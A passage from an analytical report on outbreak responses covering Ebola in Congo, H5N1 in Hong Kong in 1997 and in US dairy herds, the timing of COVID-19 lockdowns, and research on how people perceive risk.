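| 17 November–2 December | 62 |

In June 2026 the US disease control agency projected that the outbreak could reach 20,000 cases by August. WHO reported 5,794 confirmed cases as of 26 August. By contrast, cases in West Africa were still doubling every two to four weeks in September 2014.

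A steady number of new cases means that R is about one. That would be an achievement for a response without a vaccine in a war zone, but the case counts may understate transmission. Laboratories can confirm only the cases that reach them, and insecurity is rising in the areas where most transmission occurs. The virus also spread from 54 health zones in mid-August to 69 by early December, 44 of which had active transmission.

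Even if R is now one, the size of the epidemic will make it slow to end. At 62 cases a day, about 870 people fall ill every two weeks, which is roughly the time between one person falling ill with Ebola and the people they infect falling ill. If better tracing cut R to 0.5, the last cases would occur after about four and a half months. At an R of 0.9, they would occur after about two and a half years. An outbreak with only 20 cases every two weeks would end in about two months at an R of 0.5.

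An early PHEIC declaration can bring money, experts and attention, and it probably helped slow the epidemic in Congo. But it could not identify the infections of February and March or give contact tracers safe access to the people they needed to see. Uganda contained the same virus with measures that Congo also tried to use, but Uganda had far fewer people to find and could reach almost all of them.

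## H5N1 bird flu: a mass cull in 1997 and slow action on dairy farms since 2024

H5N1 bird flu is a subtype of influenza A that is highly lethal to chickens and has killed about half the people known to have caught it. Almost all known patients caught it from animals, so containment has focused on birds and cattle more than on patients. In 1997 the Hong Kong government slaughtered the territory's chickens to stop the virus. American officials have relied on testing and quarantine since it appeared in dairy herds in 2024, and it is still spreading.

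### Hong Kong, 1997

The first known human case was a three-year-old boy, who fell ill on 11 May 1997 and died in intensive care on 21 May. Chicks and ducklings at his nursery school had died before he caught the virus, and chickens had been dying on a farm in the Yuen Long district since April. According to Down To Earth's *Fowl play*, health authorities took three months to find out what had killed him, despite an autopsy and cultures sent to three laboratories abroad.

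The cull came in the last days of December, not when the virus was identified. Four people had died by then and 16 had needed hospital treatment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hong Kong Edict Spares No Fowl*. Chickens were also dying in unusual numbers at the Cheung Sha Wan wholesale market, and a laboratory had found H5 virus in samples from a Yuen Long farm. According to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, the Director of Agriculture and Fisheries declared both places infected, consulted senior veterinary staff and ordered the slaughter under existing animal health regulations. The order covered all chickens on local farms and all poultry in wholesale markets and shops.

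Workers started the cull on Monday 29 December, the day after the two places were declared infected. McGivering reported for the BBC that officials expected it to take about 24 hours. Estimates of the birds killed range from 1.2 to 1.4 million. The government asked the legislature for emergency funds, and households went without fresh chicken shortly before the New Year celebrations. Stephen Vines wrote in The Independent that the decision to cull might at least stem the panic.

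The government acted within days of finding infected chickens in the market, but more than seven months after the boy's death. The Los Angeles Times' *Hong Kong Orders Slaughter of Most Poultry to Curb Virus* later called the cull "belated" and recalled severe criticism of the authorities. One unexplained death had not been enough to justify destroying an industry's stock, and the government did so only after several people had died and a market was full of dying birds.

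The outbreak ended with 18 human cases and six deaths. *Influenza* (1998) credits the cull with stopping the virus. This is plausible because the patients had been catching it from poultry, and the government could reach nearly all the poultry. The Hong Kong government's *Government announces slaughter of chicken* counted 199 farms and about 990 shops and market stalls. Many of the birds came from mainland China, but officials could stop those at the border. In 2002, imports made up about 80 per cent of supply and most chickens passed through a single wholesale market, according to *Risk for Infection with Highly Pathogenic Influenza A Virus (H5N1) in Chickens*.

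The cull did not get rid of H5N1 for good. Ducks and geese could carry the virus without falling ill, and it survived outside Hong Kong. When it returned to the city's markets in 2001, the government slaughtered about 1.3 million more birds, according to *Lack of Evidence for Human-to-Human Transmission of Avian Influenza A (H9N2) Viruses*. This time the government acted because chickens were dying, before any people had fallen ill. From 2003 the virus spread across Asia, and later to Africa and Europe, among wild birds that no government could cull.

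### Does H5N1 really kill half its patients?

There have been about 1,000 human cases worldwide since 2003, and nearly half of those patients died. *Potential zoonotic spillover at the human–animal interface* gives WHO's figures by country up to April 2023. The table adds the American cases since then, which include one death from a related virus, H5N5.

| Place and period | Cases | Deaths | CFR |
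|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2003–April 2023 | 200 | 168 | 84% |
| Cambodia, 2003–April 2023 | 58 | 38 | 66% |
| China, 2003–April 2023 | 55 | 32 | 58% |
| Egypt, 2003–April 2023 | 359 | 120 | 33% |
| All 23 countries, 2003–April 2023 | 874 | 458 | 52% |
| United States, April 2024–November 2026 | 76 | 3 | 4% |

Many scientists suspect that missed mild infections inflate the older figures. If doctors missed nine mild infections for every case they found, the IFR would be about 5 per cent. An IFR of 1 per cent would require about 45,000 missed infections over 20 years. That is conceivable, because millions of people keep poultry. Blood tests can reveal past infections, but researchers disagree about what level of antibodies proves that someone was infected.

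The American figures support this suspicion, because health departments there look for illness among exposed workers and test people with symptoms as mild as a sore eye. But the American patients may also have had a milder disease. They caught newer strains, many received antiviral drugs early, and some may have taken in only a small dose through the eye. With only three deaths, the American CFR could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 11 per cent.

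Indonesia's CFR is two and a half times Egypt's, which could mean that Egypt found more of its mild cases, or that its patients were younger, got treatment sooner or had a less dangerous strain. Some deaths are also missed, such as those of villagers who die of pneumonia without being tested, and counting them would raise the ratio. The true IFR is probably well below 50 per cent. Even with an IFR of 5 per cent, an H5N1 virus that spread easily between people would be far deadlier than COVID-19.

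### How the virus spread through dairy herds

H5N1 probably passed from wild birds to American cattle around the start of 2024. Laboratories first found it in dairy cows in March 2024 (Avkan, Gokool and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations*). On 24 April the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ordered farmers to test milking cows before moving them between states. A national milk testing programme followed only in December, more than eight months after the discovery and at the end of the year in which cattle cases peaked.

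Milk testing worked fairly well. By October 2026, 41 states had official "Unaffected" status, according to the United States Animal Health Association (USAHA)'s *2026 Resolution 23* (2026). Nineteen states had found infected herds before that month, so at least ten must have cleared the virus, and they did so without mass culls.

In January 2026 USDA relaxed the rules on moving cattle. Cows from unaffected states no longer needed a test, and farms elsewhere could qualify by testing up to 30 cows per shipment. In May, cattle from Idaho passed this test and then infected herds in Texas and Utah. This is unsurprising, because if two cows in a shipment of 100 are infected, even a perfect test of 30 cows will miss both almost half the time. Real tests do worse in cows that look healthy. Researchers sampled 220 cows on six infected Californian dairies, and every positive sample came from a sick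 animal.

Testing a farm's pooled milk gives an earlier warning than waiting for cows to show signs of illness, by three to 14 days in one study. USAHA therefore wants two negative tests of pooled milk, at least a week apart, before a farm in an affected state can ship cows. State veterinarians had asked USDA for the same change in August, and Florida had issued its own emergency rule on movement and testing in June.

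In Washington State, a laboratory ran more than 7,000 tests on individual farms over two years without finding the virus. The first two herds tested positive on 8 October 2026, and by 30 October the state had 40 infected herds, according to *First US bird flu death in a year* (James, 2026). The number of known infected herds therefore doubled about every five days, though some of the rise came from testing every farm in the affected area weekly. The strain closely matched one from Idaho, and *Washington Reports New H5N1 Dairy Herd Case* (Martin, 2026) describes evidence that moving cattle helped bring it into the state. Officials think Oregon's outbreak probably came from Washington's Yakima valley.

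Washington may have detected the virus in its dairy herds early, but that did not contain it. The state veterinarian, Amber Itle, said in OPB's *Bird flu spreads to Washington dairy farms* (2026) that the virus was moving fast despite the containment measures. Cattle and shared equipment can carry it between farms, and flies, wind and birds might too. The state advises farmers to isolate animals they suspect are infected, but a herd may have had the virus for days before any cow looks ill.

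### Why nobody culled the cows

Infected cows eat less and produce less milk, which may be thick or discoloured. Most recover within six weeks, so a farmer who keeps a sick cow loses some weeks of income, but would lose the whole animal in a cull. Chickens usually die of H5N1, so culling an infected flock kills few birds that would have survived.

The choice also leaves others to bear some of the harm. Dairy farms lose milk and pay for veterinary care, but outbreaks in cattle have also reached nearby poultry farms and contributed to the loss of millions of birds, as Martin (2026) notes in *USDA Urged to Expand H5N1 Protection in Dairy Herds*. Dairy workers risk infection. A farmer who considers only the herd will do less than would be best for everyone.

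A cull in March 2024 might have eliminated the virus from cattle if few herds were infected and officials could have found them all. Without national milk testing, they could not have confirmed that they had found every infected herd. The virus has since reached more than 1,200 herds in 22 states, and wild birds could reintroduce it after any cull. Quarantine and milk testing would have been a better use of the first months than slaughter, and USDA could have started the testing much earlier.

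### Why so few workers were tested

Most infected workers have had sore, red eyes, which are easy to blame on dust or tiredness. Unless someone is monitoring workers for symptoms, a case is found only if the worker reports it. The second Oregon patient of 2026 did, but others have reasons not to. United Farm Workers, a trade union, believes that officials are undercounting cases in Washington State and that immigration enforcement deters workers from dealing with health services (Hassanein, 2026, *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds*). The union has no count of its own, but its explanation is plausible.

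Doctors may not think of bird flu even when a sick worker seeks help. CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action* describes surprise drills in which health facilities screened for symptoms in 93 per cent of cases but asked about exposure to bird flu in only 10 per cent. A patient with mild symptoms who does not mention contact with cows would probably go home untested.

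Outsiders may also not know which farms are infected. In July 2026 a California court let the state keep the names of quarantined dairies confidential, according to AG Information Network of the West's *Judge Upholds Confidentiality of Quarantined California Dairies*. The court thought disclosure would discourage farmers from reporting disease. South Korea's government had a similar worry about hospitals during the MERS outbreak. The argument for secrecy is stronger for farms, because the public doesn't visit them as it does hospitals, but secrecy makes it harder for clinics and workers' groups to reach the people at risk.

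Staff shortages may make the problem worse. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has lost nearly a third of its staff, according to *Bird Flu Spreads Amid Worrying Cuts to Federal Agency Oversight* (Millstein, 2026).

### Five cases in the autumn of 2026

Five dairy workers tested positive in October and November 2026, three in Washington State and two in Oregon. Four had eye symptoms. The fifth, a Yakima County resident with existing health problems, developed respiratory symptoms and died in hospital on 1 November. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) calls this the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. The United States had notified WHO of all three Washington cases by 4 November, as it must for any new influenza subtype.

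The first two American deaths had other sources. An elderly person in Louisiana died of H5N1 (announced in January 2025), and a patient in Washington State died of H5N5 in November 2025, according to ABC News' *Washington state resident dies from bird flu following exposure to infected cattle* (2026). The CDC sequenced the virus from the latest death and found no changes that would make it spread more easily or cause worse illness.

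By 27 November the country had 76 confirmed cases since April 2024. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) links 46 of them to dairy cattle, 24 to poultry farms and three to other animals, in an update reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). The source of the other three is unknown.

Public health agencies judge the risk as follows:

- **CDC:** low for the general public, but moderate to high for people in contact with infected animals or contaminated material.
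- **WHO:** low for the general public and low to moderate for people exposed at work.
- **ECDC:** low for the general public in Europe and low to moderate for people exposed to infected animals.

Little information has been available to support these judgements. In early November, Yakima County listed three human cases while a state table listed one. CDC's update of 23 November was its first major one since June and left out many details of the investigations. ECDC wrote on 1 December that nobody had disclosed further details of the second Oregon case. But *Oregon Human Case #2* (Hogvet51, 2026) quotes CDC's weekly influenza report, which described the patient as an adult dairy worker with conjunctivitis. Anyone trying to judge whether the virus is changing would also want to know when each person was exposed and how many contacts were tested.

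The death has changed the response very little. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) states that the recent cases do not change its assessment. Local officials monitor contacts, and after Oregon's first case of the year they offered antiviral drugs to the patient's household and protective equipment to farm workers. Most new pressure concerns cattle. On 6 November, two national groups of state agriculture and animal health officials asked USDA for an emergency vaccination framework for cows. They warned that the virus could become permanently established in herds, partly because immunity is short-lived and cows can catch it again. USDA supports a vaccine, and several are in field trials or awaiting approval.

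### Could tracing stop an outbreak among farm workers?

Avkan and colleagues modelled what would happen if H5N1 began to spread between people on farms. They asked British bird keepers, mostly poultry farmers, how many people they met each day. The 197 usable answers averaged 4.6. They then simulated 9,000 outbreaks for each set of assumptions, with R0 ranging from 0 to 1.1.

At an R0 of 1.1, the average outbreak reached 41 cases without controls and seven with tracing and self-isolation. The largest fell from 5,705 cases to fewer than 1,000. The main scenario assumes that:

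- 40 per cent of infected people never have symptoms, and nobody traces their contacts;
- tracers reach 40 per cent of the contacts of people with symptoms;
- traced contacts isolate on the day their symptoms begin, and those without symptoms do not isolate;
- people can infect others from one day before symptoms.

The benefit is large mainly because R0 is close to one. Under these assumptions, only about 14 per cent of infected people isolate (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6), which lowers R from 1.1 to about 0.94, just low enough for outbreaks to die out. If R0 were 2, the same measures would leave R at about 1.7 and the outbreak would keep growing. Tracing also helps less in the model as the share of infections without symptoms rises.

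American dairy workers may be harder to trace than British poultry farmers, because many live in shared housing and some avoid officials. Avkan and colleagues note that language barriers and distrust make it hard to reach casual farm workers in Britain, whose living arrangements differ from those of the farmers surveyed. They also acknowledge that people may wait to see how an illness develops before isolating. The survey's results are therefore probably optimistic for a farm in the Yakima valley.

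### The case for restraint

There is no known person-to-person spread in the American outbreak. If investigators had checked every contact of the 76 patients and found no infections, R (the average number of people each patient infects) would probably be below 0.04. Even if they had missed nine in ten onward infections, R would probably be below 0.4, and chains of transmission would die out without control measures. Poor testing could hide scattered mild infections, but sustained spread over two and a half years should have produced clusters of seriously ill people with no link to animals.

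Restrictions on the general public would therefore achieve almost nothing at present. Overreaction can also do harm, as in 1976, when the US government vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Melissa Sutton, an Oregon health official, said in Herriman (2026), *Oregon reports its first human bird flu case of 2026*, that the state's first case of the year was "not cause for alarm" and showed that surveillance was working. She was right that the case did not threaten the public, but we can't tell from one detected infection how many others went undetected.

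The same evidence does not justify delay on farms. Testing pooled milk, protecting workers' eyes and paying them to stay home when ill cost little compared with a pandemic, and most of these measures would be worthwhile even if the virus never adapted to people. If it did adapt, isolation and tracing would probably fail, as they would against other pandemic influenza, and officials would have lost the chance to act while the virus was spreading mainly among cows.

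## COVID-19: mild in most people, infectious before symptoms, and acted on late

COVID-19, like SARS, began as an unexplained pneumonia in a Chinese city, but doctors and laboratories noticed it much sooner. WHO alerted every government on 5 January 2020, about 38 days after the probable first infection. Its global alert about SARS came 116 days after the first known patient fell ill. Slow detection alone therefore cannot explain why health authorities stopped SARS but not COVID-19. Most governments lost more time after the alert than before it, while the virus spread quickly and often unnoticed.

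### From the first infection to the first lockdowns

Nobody knows exactly when the first person caught the virus. Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024), in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, simulated outbreaks that began with one infected person and kept those that matched Wuhan's 3,072 confirmed cases with symptoms by 19 January. Their median date for the first infection is 28 November 2019, with a range of 2 November to 9 December. An earlier genetic study, *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar, Worobey and colleagues, 2021), put the first infection between mid-October and mid-November, but the same team later revised this to between late October and early December.

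| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Probable first infection | 28 November 2019 | – |
| WHO learns of the Wuhan cluster | 31 December | 33 |
| China confirms spread between people | 20 January 2020 | 20 |
| WHO declares a PHEIC | 30 January | 10 |
| WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 11 March | 41 |
| England locks down | 23 March | 12 |

*COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's member states requested from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response, praises the doctors who raised the alarm. On 24 December they sent a private laboratory a sample from a patient who was not responding to the usual treatment. On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices, and a Chinese business website reported on one of them the next morning. WHO learned of the cluster on 31 December from Taiwan's disease control agency, an online bulletin on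 emerging diseases, and its own office in China, which had picked up the city's announcement of 27 cases. A genome of the virus was public by 11 January.

Confirming that people could infect one another took longer. By the end of December, doctors had seen similar chest scans in a woman, her husband and his son, though only the woman had been to the seafood market that investigators suspected as the source. But on 14 January WHO announced that there was "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", according to Savvides and Siegel. WHO did warn that such spread was possible. The Independent Panel thinks WHO could have told countries to assume that it was happening, and wants that to be the default for any new respiratory virus. Chinese authorities also tried to discipline people who shared information publicly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

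Jijón and colleagues estimate that about 63,400 people had caught the virus by around 19 January, about 5 per cent of whom appear in the records. To grow that large in 52 days, an outbreak must double about every 3.3 days. At that rate, only about 1,100 people had caught the virus by 31 December. That figure is rough, because small outbreaks grow unevenly and because the model's reproduction number and chance of detecting a case come from other studies. But it suggests that nearly all of these infections happened in the three weeks after officials learned of the cluster but before they confirmed that people were spreading the virus.

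WHO's Emergency Committee was divided on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern when it met on 22 and 23 January, as Wuhan was going into lockdown. The Director-General declared one a week later, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel believes the outbreak already met the criteria on 22 January, so the declaration could have come about eight days earlier.

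### The lost month

Most governments did little for weeks after the declaration, and the Independent Panel calls it "glaringly obvious" that February 2020 was a lost month. The committee had advised on 30 January that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. By 11 March there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries.

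It says governments delayed because they did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because, while they were unsure how serious the disease would be, waiting seemed less damaging than acting. Many governments acted only once their hospitals were filling with very sick people, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the panel's companion report.

Britain's public inquiry came to the same conclusion about February. Hallett says in her statement as the inquiry's chair, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, that all four UK governments knew of a worst case in which up to 80 per cent of the population caught the virus. If 1 per cent of those people died, the UK would lose more than 500,000 people. Ministers still did not treat the matter as urgent. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*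 (2025) partly blames this on misleading assurances from the health department that the country was well prepared.

Governments that wanted to act in February also faced shortages. Early that month, WHO's Director-General warned of four-to-six-month delays in supplies of masks and protective suits. More frightened governments could have ordered sooner, but not all of them could have received their orders.

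### Infectious before symptoms

Isolating people with symptoms could stop COVID-19 only if theta, the share of transmission from people without symptoms, was below 1/R0. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated R0 in England at 2.8, so the limit was about 36 per cent. Most early estimates of the share of transmission before symptoms are higher than that, even without counting transmission from people who never develop symptoms.

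| Place and method | Share of transmission before symptoms |
|---|---|
| Beijing, contact tracing | At least 15% |
| Singapore, modelling | 48% |
| Hunan province, contact tracing | 59% |
| China, modelling | 62% |

The Beijing figure comes from *Role of presymptomatic transmission of COVID-19* (Zhang, Muscatello and colleagues, 2020). It is a minimum because relatives usually meet a patient both before and after symptoms begin, so tracers often cannot tell when the infection happened. *Management strategies in a SEIR-type model of COVID 19 community spread* cites the two modelling estimates.

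In Hunan, the share was 51 per cent up to 23 January and 77 per cent afterwards, when the province was intensively tracing and isolating cases, according to *Infectivity, susceptibility, and risk factors associated with SARS-CoV-2 transmission*. Isolation itself raises theta, so the 51 per cent figure better reflects how the virus spreads without intervention, and it is still well above the limit.

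Johansson and colleagues' estimate of 59 per cent, which also covers people who never fall ill, may be somewhat high. It assumes that 30 per cent of infected people never develop symptoms. *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections* later put that share at 19 per cent in studies of contacts and outbreaks, though the results varied enormously. It also found that a contact's risk of infection was about a third as high if the infected person had no symptoms. With those two figures, Johansson and colleagues' model gives an estimate of about 50 per cent.

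Doctors also saw patients too late to isolate them when they were most infectious. In Hunan, infectiousness peaked about two days before symptoms, and Savvides and Siegel cite a Chinese study in which patients first sought care an average of 2.5 days after symptoms began. A typical patient was therefore more than four days past the peak when they first sought care. SARS patients, by contrast, became most infectious in their second week of illness.

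In February 2020, officials could not be sure that people spread the virus before they had symptoms. In the best-known early report, a Chinese businesswoman seemed to have infected colleagues in Germany before she felt ill, but she later remembered having symptoms at the time. Most laboratory studies began taking swabs only after patients fell ill. As late as June, a WHO official called transmission by people without symptoms "very rare", then clarified the remark. Governments that prepared for a second SARS were following the closest precedent, but their plans would fail if the new virus, unlike SARS, spread before symptoms.

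### Mild for most people and deadly for the old

Knock and colleagues estimate that at the start of the epidemic about 2.5 per cent of infected people in England needed hospital care and 1.0 per cent died. The share who died fell to about 0.8 per cent by the end of the first wave, probably because hospitals got better at treating patients and became less overcrowded.

The IFR rose steeply with age, especially above 65. Among people aged 80 or over who lived outside care homes, it was about 8 per cent. Among care home residents it was about 23 per cent, and they accounted for over a quarter of England's deaths in the first wave. London, where people are younger, had an IFR of only 0.6 per cent. Many younger adults could correctly conclude that they were in little danger, but they could still infect people at much higher risk.

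Deaths also lagged infections by about three weeks, so when England recorded its first death on 5 March, several thousand people had probably already caught the virus.

### Misreading the death rate

By 23 January, China had reported 25 deaths among 830 cases, a CFR of 3.0 per cent. By 4 February, it had reported 425 deaths among 20,471 cases, a CFR of 2.1 per cent. The published CFR for SARS was 1.9 per cent soon after the global alert in 2003, so COVID-19's published death rate was at least as alarming at a similar stage. But the SARS figure proved far too low, while the COVID-19 figures, which left out many mild infections, were two or three times the IFR that Knock and colleagues later found in England.

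On 3 March 2020 WHO's Director-General said that 3.4 per cent of reported COVID-19 patients worldwide had died. This figure left out people with mild infections, as sceptics pointed out, but that did not show that COVID-19 was like seasonal flu, which kills roughly one in a thousand of those who fall ill and spreads among people who mostly have some immunity.

Comparing death tolls was even more misleading, because the epidemic was growing so quickly. On 9 March, Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that flu killed tens of thousands of Americans a year without anything shutting down, whereas COVID-19 had killed 22. The American epidemic was then doubling in less than three days, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic*. If deaths double every three days, 22 become more than 22,000 in a month. The actual total a month later was about 16,000, even though most states had by then told people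 to stay at home.

Testing rules hid much of the spread. Many countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan. Most of the infected people they found had therefore travelled, which seemed to confirm that the virus was not spreading locally. The United States found its first case with no known link to travel on 26 February, in California, and New York City found its first case three days later. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus had arrived by early February at the latest, according to *Covid-19*, a review of early cases.

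Doctors had wanted to test the Californian patient days earlier, but the patient did not meet the federal criteria. The CDC then extended testing to severely ill people with no known source of infection, which still left out nearly everyone who had caught the virus. Britain instead narrowed its testing on 12 March, when it stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital. Under such rules, officials saw only a few severe cases and may have thought they had more time than they did.

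### What a week was worth

Knock and colleagues tried to estimate the harm caused by England's delay by changing the date of the first lockdown in a model of the epidemic. They modelled seven regions separately, included different age groups, hospitals and care homes, and fitted the model to data on deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibodies in blood donors.

| Start of lockdown | Deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% credible interval |
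|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| 23 March, the actual date | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

Britain's inquiry adopted the resulting figure of about 23,000 fewer deaths. In February 2026 Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused it of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They have a point about the precision, since the model's interval runs from about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. Nobody can check how people would have behaved under an earlier lockdown, and they might have obeyed it less strictly with fewer deaths in the news. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner. The number is therefore uncertain, but the delay still did harm,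 because infections were growing exponentially until people reduced their contacts.

A simpler study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated that acting a week earlier would have saved 34,000 lives. Its estimate may be higher because it moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. It also found that the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69, in which case waiting did not spare the economy either.

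Pei and colleagues estimated that acting a week earlier in the United States would have prevented 62 per cent of reported infections and 55 per cent of reported deaths in the first months of the pandemic, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). According to a Johns Hopkins review, however, the study lumps all control measures together and applies mainly to densely populated cities.

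The government's orders may also deserve less credit than these studies imply. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* estimates that closing down two weeks earlier would have cut Spain's deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic from 23,467 to 3,487. If people had changed their own behaviour equally early, without any closure, deaths would have fallen to 11,430, which is more than half of the same reduction.

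A lockdown on 16 March would not have contained the virus, which would still have killed tens of thousands of people in England and been present in every region. To end all chains of transmission with less disruption, the government would probably have had to act in February, when Britain had only a few known cases and no known deaths.

### The governments that did not wait

Several governments took serious measures before anyone in their country had died.

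- **Taiwan** had announced by 1 January that it would screen arriving travellers.
- **Vietnam's** deputy prime minister ordered an urgent action plan on 16 January, a week before the country's first confirmed case.
- **South Korea** had four known cases on 27 January, when officials asked companies to develop tests. It approved the first one a week later, under an emergency power that it had created after MERS.
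- **New Zealand** barred most foreign travellers coming from mainland China from 3 February and found its first case on 28 February. It locked down on 25 March, four days before its first death.

By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven deaths, New Zealand 25, Vietnam 35 and South Korea about 900. England, with roughly the population of South Korea, had recorded more than 66,000 deaths by early December.

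The stage of the epidemic at lockdown mattered more than the date. New Zealand's lockdown began two days after England's, but New Zealand had about 200 known cases, whereas the UK had more than 6,000 and over 300 deaths.

The Independent Panel found that most of the governments that reacted to the first reports from Wuhan had experienced SARS or MERS. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia in China already looked dangerous to them, so they acted without waiting to learn the new disease's death rate. They also had plans, trained staff and agencies dating from those outbreaks, so it is hard to separate the effect of fear from that of preparation.

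Experience with SARS was neither necessary nor sufficient for containing COVID-19. New Zealand, which had no SARS deaths, contained it, though it had the advantage of watching Wuhan and then Italy before its own epidemic took off. Canada had 43 SARS deaths, far more than Vietnam's five, yet recorded more than 15,000 deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. The Independent Panel also found that no measure of formal preparedness had predicted how well countries would perform. The United States had the highest score on the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of readiness for outbreaks, but failed to contain the virus.

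### Was it geography?

One objection is that these countries could close their borders more easily. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea's only land border is almost impassable. New Zealand is also remote, and it found its first case four weeks after Britain did. The virus was introduced to Britain more than a thousand separate times in the first wave, many of them from Spain, France and Italy. Even if contact tracers had missed only a small fraction of these introductions, they would still have faced several outbreaks. Italy had even less chance of containing the virus, because it was probably spreading there before any European government knew what to look for.

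Geography made containment easier, but Vietnam had fewer than 1,500 confirmed cases in 2020 despite sharing a land border of about 1,300 kilometres with China. Its younger population helps explain why it had few deaths, but not why it had few cases. South Korea still admitted travellers from most of China in February. Later that month it used mass testing and tracing to control a large outbreak around a church in Daegu without a national lockdown. China stopped an epidemic that had already infected tens of thousands of people, but it did so by confining whole cities, which caused great hardship for their residents.

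Britain is also an island and could have restricted travel in February, as New Zealand did against WHO's advice, but this would have been harder to justify because Britain had so much more trade and traffic. The restrictions would also have worked only if they had covered Europe as well as China. If a government waits for local deaths before restricting travel, the virus will already be in the country.

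Border controls mattered most after a country had ended its first outbreak, when they helped keep the virus out. Even then, containment was temporary. Vietnam lost control of the more transmissible Delta variant in mid-2021, before most of its people had received a vaccine. Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand kept deaths comparatively low until vaccines were widely available, and then let the virus spread.

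## Do frightening diseases get a faster response?

Experience of SARS or MERS led several governments to act against COVID-19 before anyone knew how deadly it was. Perceived severity evidently depends on more than the death rate, and psychologists have studied the other factors since the 1970s.

### What makes a risk feel dangerous

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published ratings of 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands scored each hazard from one to seven on nine scales, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well science understands the risk, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it.

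Many of these scores rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated answers. Two dimensions accounted for 80 per cent of the variation. Slovic later called them dread and unknown risk. People dread hazards that seem fatal, catastrophic and hard to control. Unknown risks are new and poorly understood, and their harm is delayed.

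Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 American adults. The ranking of hazards by risk had changed little in 35 years (rank correlation 0.83), and two similar dimensions explained 84 per cent of the variation. Dread had become more important, and its share rose from 21 to 37 per cent. But people judged hazards that scored high on the unknown dimension to be less risky. This may be partly because hazards that scored high on that dimension now also tended to be unlikely to kill, such as food colouring.

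Evidence from a much larger set of hazards also supports dread more than unfamiliarity as a factor in perceived risk. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks. One dimension closely resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and did not match Slovic's "unknown" dimension well.

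These results describe averages. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025), 382 people rated 24 activities. Both of the original dimensions appeared in the average ratings, but there was only modest support for them in individual answers. The dimensions are therefore a poor guide to how a particular doctor or minister will judge a new disease. Individuals also tended to see little risk in activities they thought beneficial, which would fit the Saudi camel owners who refused to believe their animals carried MERS.

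### Slow harm and recent shocks

Fox-Glassman and Weber collected ratings that give some evidence on whether people fear slow harm less. On the scale for delay, raters placed 12 of the 30 hazards closer to delayed than immediate. Those 12 had an average risk score of 29, against 39 for the other 18. The comparison is crude, because the delayed group includes vaccines and food colouring, which seldom kill anyone. Once Fox-Glassman and Weber accounted for the other eight scales, delay had no significant effect.

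Smoking scored 56, more than motor vehicles, although its harm takes decades to appear. People can evidently fear something that kills slowly, once they know it does. But it took many years of research and public campaigns to teach them this about smoking, and officials in a fast-growing outbreak may have only weeks.

Deaths that happen together also attract more attention than scattered ones. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of plane crashes, which people tend to fear more than heart disease, although heart disease kills far more people. In February 2020, most of the deaths that British ministers had to worry about were still only projected.

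Participants in Fox-Glassman and Weber's August 2013 survey thought general aviation, which is mostly private flying, was much more likely to kill many people at once than raters had in 1978. Psychologists have long argued that people judge an event to be likelier when they can easily recall an example, and Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that this affected their results, because an Asiana Airlines jet had crashed in San Francisco a few weeks before the survey. The crash is not a convincing explanation, because the jet was an airliner and commercial aviation had become less dreaded since 1978.

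### Does severity or likelihood change behaviour?

Someone may believe a disease is terrible and still take no precautions because they think they are unlikely to catch it. Theories of health behaviour therefore distinguish between how serious people think a disease is and how susceptible they feel, as *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* explains.

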